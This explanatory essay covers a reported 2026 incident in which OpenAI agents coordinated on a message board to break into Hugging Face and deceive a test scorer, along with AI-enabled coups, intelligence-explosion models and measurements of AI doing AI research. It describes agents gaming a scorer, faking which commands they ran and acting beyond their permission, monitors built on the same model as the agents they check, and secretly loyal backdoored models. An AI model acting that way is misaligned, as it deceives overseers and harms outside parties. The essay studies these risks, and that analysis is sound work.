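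Among people, though, a common interest is often not enough to secure cooperation, because of the free-riding that Olson described. METR noticed no free-riding among the agents, although the trick would have helped even those that had not contributed. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs ended. One agent with a large budget of computing time became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. It told others to recruit volunteers, from among agents with little budget left, for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' own tasks. One agent volunteered, then tried to delay by two hours, and seems to have gone ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

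Many volunteers sacrificed little, because they had nearly run out of budget or had already concluded that the scorer would fail them for having seen the flag. Agents with more to lose sometimes acted differently. For example, the agent that first proposed planting scripts to spy on the scorer deleted its own script minutes before submitting, after reasoning that the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit.

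The agents also coordinated imperfectly. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied. Others overwrote shared files or ignored requests to pause. After agents had accidentally posted under each other's names, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys to do so. Even copies of one model evidently need a way to tell who is speaking. They are also easy to mislead. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A person who could write to the board might have stopped or redirected the attack in much the same way.

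A few agents did object. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and OpenAI quotes others that declined. Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. Yet METR found no agent that alerted a human. In all the transcripts, it found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone.

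METR found no reports in about 1,300 transcripts, but that doesn't rule out reports in a larger plot. If the agents had decided independently, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1 in 430. At that rate, 8,000 copies would produce around 18 reports. Because the agents influenced each other, the transcripts contain less information than 1,300 separate trials would, so the true rate could be even higher. The agents also had no obvious way to contact people. A developer that gave every agent a simple reporting channel and trained it to use the channel might get a very different result.

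The attack is weaker evidence about secrecy than about cooperation, because the agents made little effort to hide from people. They worked hard to deceive the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command while it ran another. But METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid human detection. OpenAI still missed the attack while it was happening. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), the company apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outside firm until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report adds that in late May an internal team saw an agent use a message board, and that staff investigating suspicious activity on 27 June decided there was no need to stop the test.

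The agents' plans were in a plain written record for days, but nobody was reading it. Human conspirators can meet in a park and leave no record, whereas these agents wrote down their messages and their reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during this test. That estimate comes from the company whose monitoring failed, and it concerns agents that were not trying to evade such a monitor.

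Several features of the test made cooperation more likely. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In a later experiment, it found that the tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when models run with the instructions and software its customers get. OpenAI also traces the unauthorised messaging to training in which agents learned to work together through an approved tool. This suggests that identical weights do not produce cooperation by themselves, and they may not be necessary for it, since about 5% of the attackers ran on a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune he was "not so surprised" by the collusion, because the industry increasingly builds agents to collaborate.

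METR's investigation also had a problem with correlated behaviour. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators analysed them with copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on. These copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case the analysis failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the copies lying but could not rule it out. Having AI systems monitor each other is much less useful when they are the same model.

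Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had adapted for his count of copies, was one of the METR investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she gives her personal view that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could draw in newer models and gradually take control of the company's work, and governments and armies might by then depend on its systems. One commenter listed possible routes to takeover, from engineered pathogens to a robot coup, and thought most would not be available so soon. Another read her as predicting only the covert operation within six months.

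The second reading makes her view easier to defend, but the percentage still measures an impression. The agents wanted to pass a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything more harmful. Their organisation was also fragile. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside shut them down, and the attack lost all of its main coordinators. The board remained, and later agents found it and adopted its methods. After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model that had supplied about 95% of the attackers. The attack does show that hundreds of agents can find each other, divide up work and join in something that many of them recognise as forbidden, which human plotters have always found hard.

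### Human plotters with AI helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that people who want power can also use obedient copies. The soldiers and officials a dictator depends on can refuse orders, and this has protected countries when their laws alone would not have. If AI systems can do their work, a very small group, or even one person, could attempt a coup without winning over anyone else. The paper argues that this could happen even in an established democracy, and it describes three ways AI would make a coup easier.

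Singular loyalty is the most open of these. A head of state or a general replaces human staff, who owed their loyalty to the law, with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leader doesn't have to hide this, because each replacement can look like a reasonable way to save money or respond faster. The coup plotters in Moscow in 1991 needed the consent of the Alpha unit's officers, but they could have used a unit of loyal machines without anyone else's consent.

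Armies are far from automated and will probably keep humans in important positions for a long time, which gives some protection. But coups have succeeded with a small part of the armed forces while the rest waited to see who would win, so automating a few units near the capital could matter more than the average level of automation across the army. A leader would also have to get the systems approved, and legislators or military lawyers could insist that the systems refuse illegal orders. The paper recommends rules of this kind. They have to be in place before the systems are deployed, since a leader who already controls the systems has little reason to accept limits.

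Secret loyalty is harder to guard against. Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve a hidden master while it appears to serve its users. For example, military robots could pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. The correlation between copies only helps the plotter here, because one act of sabotage in training affects every machine that runs the model. If the model then helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

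The plotter would, however, have to get the sabotage past colleagues who can inspect the data and code, and would probably need some of them as accomplices. Any accomplice could leak the plot, though there might be only a handful of them instead of thousands, and fewer still if AI systems take over most of the company's research. The loyalty also has to stay hidden in every test and conversation until the day of the coup, and one copy that reveals it discredits all the others. The paper therefore recommends that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Those systems would be less alike, so one saboteur could not corrupt them all. The Hugging Face attack involved two models, which raises some doubt about how much variety helps, though both came from the same developer.

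Both kinds of loyalty assume that the plotter can make AI systems obey. If developers cannot reliably do this, a dictator's AI guards might disobey the dictator too, and a human coup could turn into an AI takeover. The agents in July showed that this difficulty is real when they ignored clear instructions about which flaw they were allowed to use. The difficulty is not very reassuring, because a person desperate for power may accept a high risk of failure. Preventing AI takeovers can also conflict with preventing human coups. An AI system that obeys its owner in everything is less likely to seize power on its own, but it is an ideal accomplice. A system that refuses to help with a coup has to judge which orders are legitimate, and people then depend on its judgement.

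The third route is exclusive access. A few senior people at an AI company or in a government could use its most capable models for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design before anyone else has anything comparable. This would in effect give them thousands of skilled advisers whom nobody else could hire and who would not talk to journalists. The paper's remedy is to share the most capable systems among several bodies that can check each other. Critics can reasonably reply that competition already provides much of this check, since rival companies tend to release similar models within months and a coup takes time to prepare. That protection depends on how far a developer can pull ahead in those months, which in turn depends on how quickly AI systems can improve their successors.

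## How AI research done by AI could accelerate

AI systems might be able to design much more capable successors within a few months, whereas people who plot to seize power cannot make themselves much cleverer in that time. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

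Better researchers speed up progress only if they improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if machines did all the research, explosive progress might not follow, because ideas could become harder to find or some other input could run short. Ideas have become harder to find in industries from farming to computer chips, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

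Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the missing step with a small example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. (Davidson also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*.) In the example, a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

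Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to go from one researcher to two. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months for the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18 after that. Progress slows down although the number of researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, two researchers finish the next three papers in a month and a half, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, infinitely many doublings then fit into eight months, including the two months for the first. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows less than twofold.

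### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard model in symbols. Let *C* be the computing power a developer devotes to research, and *A* the efficiency of its AI software, meaning how much research labour it gets from each unit of computing power. The total research labour is then

*L* = *C* × *A*.

The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that the rate at which technology improves depends on the amount of labour and on how far the technology has already come:

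d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *δ* is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. With *λ* = 0.7, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce only 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62 times as much. The exponent *β* accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With *β* = 0.4, each time *A* doubles, the percentage improvement from the same amount of labour falls by about 24%.

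Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* and holding *C* fixed gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*,

where *k* combines the constants. If *r* is exactly 1, *A* grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. Since *r* exceeds 1 whenever *λ* exceeds *β*, the question Good passed over is whether the extra labour from a doubling outweighs the extra difficulty.

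With *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.4, *r* is 1.3. Doubling *A* doubles the labour, which multiplies the pace of research by 1.62, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.76. The growth rate therefore becomes 1.23 times as high, and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. The whole infinite series of doublings takes about 5.3 times as long as the first. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software has recently doubled about every six months. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 4.9, 4.0 and 3.2 months, and the whole series takes about 32 months.

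If *β* is instead 1, ideas get harder to find much faster. Then *r* is 0.7, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes more than seven months and the tenth takes more than three years.

These values are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. If *β* is 0.6 instead of 0.4, *r* falls to 1.1 and the full series takes seven and a half years instead of 32 months.

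The meaning of *r* varies between papers. Eth and Davidson use it for the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In Jones's symbols that number is *λ*/*β*, which is 1.75 in the example rather than 1.3. Both versions of *r* pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so either one shows whether progress speeds up, but the same value of *r* implies a different rate in each. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last in Ord's equation and 35% longer in Eth and Davidson's version, which ignores duplicated effort.

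The equation also describes something narrower than Good had in mind. *A* measures how cheaply a developer can run AI researchers of a given quality, so the equation captures growth in the amount of labour but not in its intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more effective.

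### How short a round can be

For *r* above 1, the equation makes *A* infinite at a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting before then, much as a population stops growing exponentially when it runs out of space. But some papers reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time, and it is easy to overlook that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

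Ord shows that the growth rate of *A* can keep rising without *A* ever becoming infinite. This happens if *A* increases at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, which could be the case if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. But few formulas produce growth that is faster than exponential and still finite at every date, so this possibility would hardly matter if research were continuous.

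In practice, however, someone has to build each improvement into a successor before the successor can do better research. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. The growth equation leaves it out, treating every new idea as if it made the researchers more efficient immediately. For *A* to become infinite by a certain date, the AI systems would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds would have to shrink towards zero, and fast enough to fit. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, all fit into one year. If the rounds instead take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit.

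In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which each round of improvement takes half as long as the last. Suppose AIs doing the research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. The arithmetic works only if chip factories can also indefinitely keep halving the time they take to bring each new design into production.

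Suppose instead that training and testing a successor takes at least three months. The table applies this to the example with *r* = 1.3 and a first doubling of six months. In the middle column, each round doubles *A* once and takes at least three months. In the last column, every round takes exactly three months, and the gain per round grows according to the equation.

| Months since start | *A* with no minimum | *A* with one doubling per round | *A* with growing gains per round |
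|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| 24 | 100 | 64 | 19 |
| 30 | 11,000 | 256 | 64 |
| 33 | infinite since month 32 | 512 | 135 |
| 45 | – | 8,200 | 13,000 |

In the middle column, *A* settles into exponential growth, doubling every three months. In the last column, growth starts more slowly because researchers benefit from their improvements only at the end of each round. But it keeps speeding up, and *A* more than quadruples in the final three months. A minimum generation time therefore prevents *A* from becoming infinite but still allows very fast growth.

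Ord finds a pattern like the following quite plausible. Progress would first run at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI systems took over more of the work and shortened each round of improvement. It would then continue at a high but steady rate, and eventually level off as the improvements ran out.

How short each round of research could become depends on what the researchers are improving. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better pre-training method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research.

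He also warns that the lack of infinitely fast progress is no reason for comfort. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the world would still get ten years of progress, at the old rate, every year.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues state a more general condition, which does not depend on Jones's exact formula. They ask when AI progress would be self-sustaining, by which they mean that it keeps speeding up although human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Progress accelerates if the product of three of these is greater than 1:

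return to research × effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which software efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, after accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. Effort per unit of capability is the percentage by which a developer's effective research effort rises when its models become 1% more capable. Capability per unit of efficiency is the percentage by which the models' capability rises when the developer's training methods become 1% more efficient.

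Ord's equation is the special case in which a 1% gain in efficiency gives exactly 1% more research labour. The other two elasticities then multiply to 1, so the product equals the return to research, which is *λ*/*β* in Jones's symbols and 1.75 in the example. If 1% more efficiency added only 0.5% to research effort, because half of what research needs is something AI cannot supply, the product would fall to 0.875. Progress would then slow down, even though ideas had not become any harder to find.

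Because the condition is a product, a single elasticity that is low enough can prevent acceleration. A laboratory might have brilliant AI researchers and still see no acceleration if their ideas barely improve the next model. The elasticities can also change, so a loop that speeds up this year may slow down the next. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the product is below 1 now but rising.

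They also describe a slower loop through the economy. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. This loop could relieve a shortage that would otherwise stop the acceleration, but only as fast as factories and power stations can be built. Local opposition can also slow it in America, where at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

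### What could run short

The most widely discussed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Researchers, whether human or AI, usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million researchers may have to wait for the same machines. They could choose their experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early, but after that, more researchers would add little.

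A shortage of chips for the final training run could also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it further does nothing until the developer gets more chips. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to grow. AI researchers with a fixed set of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that improve runs of the size they can already do.

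Data is a third possible shortage, and it would affect some fields more than others. AI systems can write programming exercises and check the answers automatically, so they can make much of their own training material for programming. Ord notes that in fields where nobody can reliably score an answer, even unlimited computing power might not bring a model up to human level.

Human judgement may be the hardest input to replace. Researchers speak of "taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. If people still had to choose which questions to pursue, and this took a tenth of the original research time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold. The loop would then produce one large jump in speed and no further acceleration.

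Cunningham and colleagues expect such jumps, which they call growth spurts, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure a thousand times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by just under half. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other procedure.

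### The case for an explosion in software alone

Eth and Davidson argue that AI progress could speed up dramatically even without more chips, once AI systems can do every part of AI research. As in Karnofsky's estimate, the computing power that trained the system would then run copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect these copies to match millions of top researchers. They acknowledge that the first systems may need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought, but they expect this requirement to fall soon afterwards. They roughly estimate that the doubling time for software would drop from about six months to one or two months.

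Whether it kept falling would depend on the return to research. Eth and Davidson use estimates by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, software efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these estimates are above 1, so Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback loop is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

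A serious gap in this evidence is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to people may have come from extra experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the case in which computing power contributes about two thirds of research output. In that case, holding computing power fixed cuts the effective return by a factor of about three, to below 1.

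How much a fixed number of chips would matter depends on how well researchers can replace experiments with thought. Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists apply to workers and machines. If *L* is research labour and *K* is computing power, both set to 1 today, and the two count equally, the pace of progress is

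[½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

*ρ* measures how easily labour and chips can replace each other. If it is negative, progress with no extra chips cannot exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*) times today's pace, even with unlimited labour. The table shows the pace with a thousand times today's labour and the same number of chips, alongside this ceiling.

| *ρ* | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
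| 0 | 32 | none |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only explosion would end early. Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15 and gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero for AI research.

The estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to machinery changed by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. They also cover only additional workers, not workers who become cleverer or think faster. In a small survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. AI researchers also often learn from small models, whereas a washing-machine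 factory cannot test its ideas on a tiny washing machine.

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that these still need as much computing power as before. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

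That is a good answer to the claim that progress needs many huge experiments. It is weaker evidence about progress with a fixed number of chips, because the total supply was growing rapidly during those ten years. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best attempt so far to measure the effect directly, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their results, as Ho and Whitfill recommend.

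Davidson thinks *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, a shortage of chips would matter little at first but much more after labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10–40%. By this he means software gains equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, in less than a year and with no new hardware. A thousandfold gain would not count, though it would still transform what a developer could do.

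Eth and Davidson also discuss a second obstacle, which is that each new generation of models could take months to train. They reply that better algorithms make training more efficient, so training runs could get shorter as progress continued. But a developer that uses an efficiency gain to shorten its training run cannot use the same gain to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, build a fuller model that includes how far software is from its ultimate limits, so the growth it projects eventually stops.

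### What a faster pace would change

People would notice the construction of data centres for a very large population of AI systems, but an explosion in software would weaken this protection by letting more systems run on the same chips. In the example with *r* = 1.3, efficiency rises sixteenfold in 18 months. If those gains apply to running models, chips that initially ran 800,000 copies can then run almost 13 million. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for regulating AI use computing hardware to identify dangerous systems, and that these measures would soon become outdated if software improved while the hardware stayed the same.

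Faster progress would also make a short lead more valuable. If efficiency doubles every six months, a company that is three months behind its rival is about 70% as efficient. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves the company one-eighth as efficient. Competition between AI companies would then offer much less protection against a few people with exclusive access to the leading system.

Ord warns that a single misaligned AI system, if it worked on its successors, could deliberately corrupt every later generation. A human conspiracy has no equivalent, since it cannot choose the character of the next generation of officers by altering one file. Faster research would also give people fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived.

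An acceleration might improve some of the skills a takeover requires more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, an acceleration is more likely in narrow skills that a computer can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. Skill at winning over officials or running a country might improve much more slowly. A rapid acceleration could therefore produce AI systems that are extraordinarily good at attacking computers but only moderately good at politics.

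People would still have some control over the pace, because the work would run on a developer's chips and each major round would need a new training run. Ord lists speed limits, enforced pauses and continued human control as possible restrictions. He also suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. Shorter rounds would be a warning that people had less time to inspect each system before it helped build the next.

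## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI research meets their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires three elasticities to multiply to more than 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. One point is a small gain, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%.

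To see where the 15% comes from, suppose a developer's software becomes 1% more efficient. Based on how index scores have risen with training compute, this adds about 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by 0.98%. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the paper assumes that 1% more effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient. The original 1% gain therefore leads to a further gain of 0.98%, just short of the 1% needed to keep progress at a constant speed, which would require 15.4% per point. At 9% per point, the further gain is only 0.59%, and progress would slow down unless the developer added staff or chips.

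The 9% comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, 16 points would have made them more than nine times as productive.

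The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also applies only to people's output, and research needs chips as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, and the loop returns 0.19%.

Other plausible inputs push the result above 1. The paper assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but it also cites a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. With that estimate and the same growth in effort, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the loop would return about 1.2%. The 9% per point is also an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. The calibration is therefore weak evidence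 that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, and no evidence that it is far off.

### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures that the company wants to publish regularly, including an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, when more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

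Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A lenient rater would inflate both the February and August figures, so the rise is more informative than either figure alone, if Anthropic used the same method for both.

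The index doesn't measure speed, because the same value is consistent with different speedups. Suppose it counts work by the time people used to spend on it. If the 26% of work that Claude now leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If, in addition, the work on which Claude collaborates took half as long as before, research would go about 2.4 times as fast.

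Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, includes a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is the part of research that suits a computer best, because Anthropic chooses the goal and the measure of success in advance and Claude can test every attempt immediately. The test is also weak evidence of how much faster a full-sized training run could become, since engineers have presumably made the code for those runs efficient already.

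A more open-ended project studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

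Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, using 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. This judge preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments in which the researcher had chosen poorly, so these results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is a fairer measure, though with 129 cases it is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

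The fourfold gain in the calibration matches a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Such estimates can be unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may still be poor at judging their effect.

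METR (2026) found that a similar survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report, gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI research could accelerate before AI did all of it. This objection applies to any reassurance based on the absence of work at AL5, because a company in which people still supervise everything could move several times as fast as before.

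Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share doubled about every 27 days on average, although it may have started near zero. This growth suggests that OpenAI finds the work valuable enough to give up other uses of its chips. But the figure measures an input to research, and increasing that input 100-fold could produce far less than 100 times the results.

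### Whether progress has sped up

The most direct evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside investigators extensive access. The blogger thezvi summarizes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, here means AI systems developing their own successors.) METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, though with less certainty. If "most" means more than half of the additional speed, AI's contribution alone would have made progress at least 1.5 times as fast.

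The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. With those models included, thezvi writes, the evidence no longer fits a single jump in capabilities with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, though someone who looked only at public models could argue for that reading. Outsiders cannot check much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. For example, METR reports no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

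The pace of progress can double even if the loop returns less than 1%. If each gain in capability makes researchers more productive, progress speeds up as long as the company keeps adding chips and staff. The acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if it would continue without those additions. METR's estimate and the calibration therefore measure different things. The groups that produced them also overlap, since Cunningham works at METR.

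Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published before METR's assessment, was more sceptical. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a great deal. He also warned that a recent jump in performance on agentic tasks was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. METR had much more data, so its estimate deserves more weight, but its lower bound of 1.3 would still fit a modest acceleration.

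METR also measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these three examples do not show an acceleration, although the second year's growth matches a doubling every four months.

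METR could establish only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks were too short to measure a longer one. Longer tasks are expensive to make because someone has to find out how long skilled people take to do them. The measure has therefore become least informative when it matters most. A horizon at 50% success is also weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a long plan in which any single mistake would expose it.

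### Fast and slow forecasts

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from 12 hours in early 2026 to a 40-hour working week after about seven months and a 160-hour working month after about 15, in the first half of 2027. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, these steps would take about 12 and 26 months, which delays month-long tasks by only about a year.

Several forecasts imply even faster progress. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expects his company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Both men's companies benefit if investors believe them. But thezvi, who sells no AI and thinks such rapid progress would probably kill everyone, writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings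 puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does.

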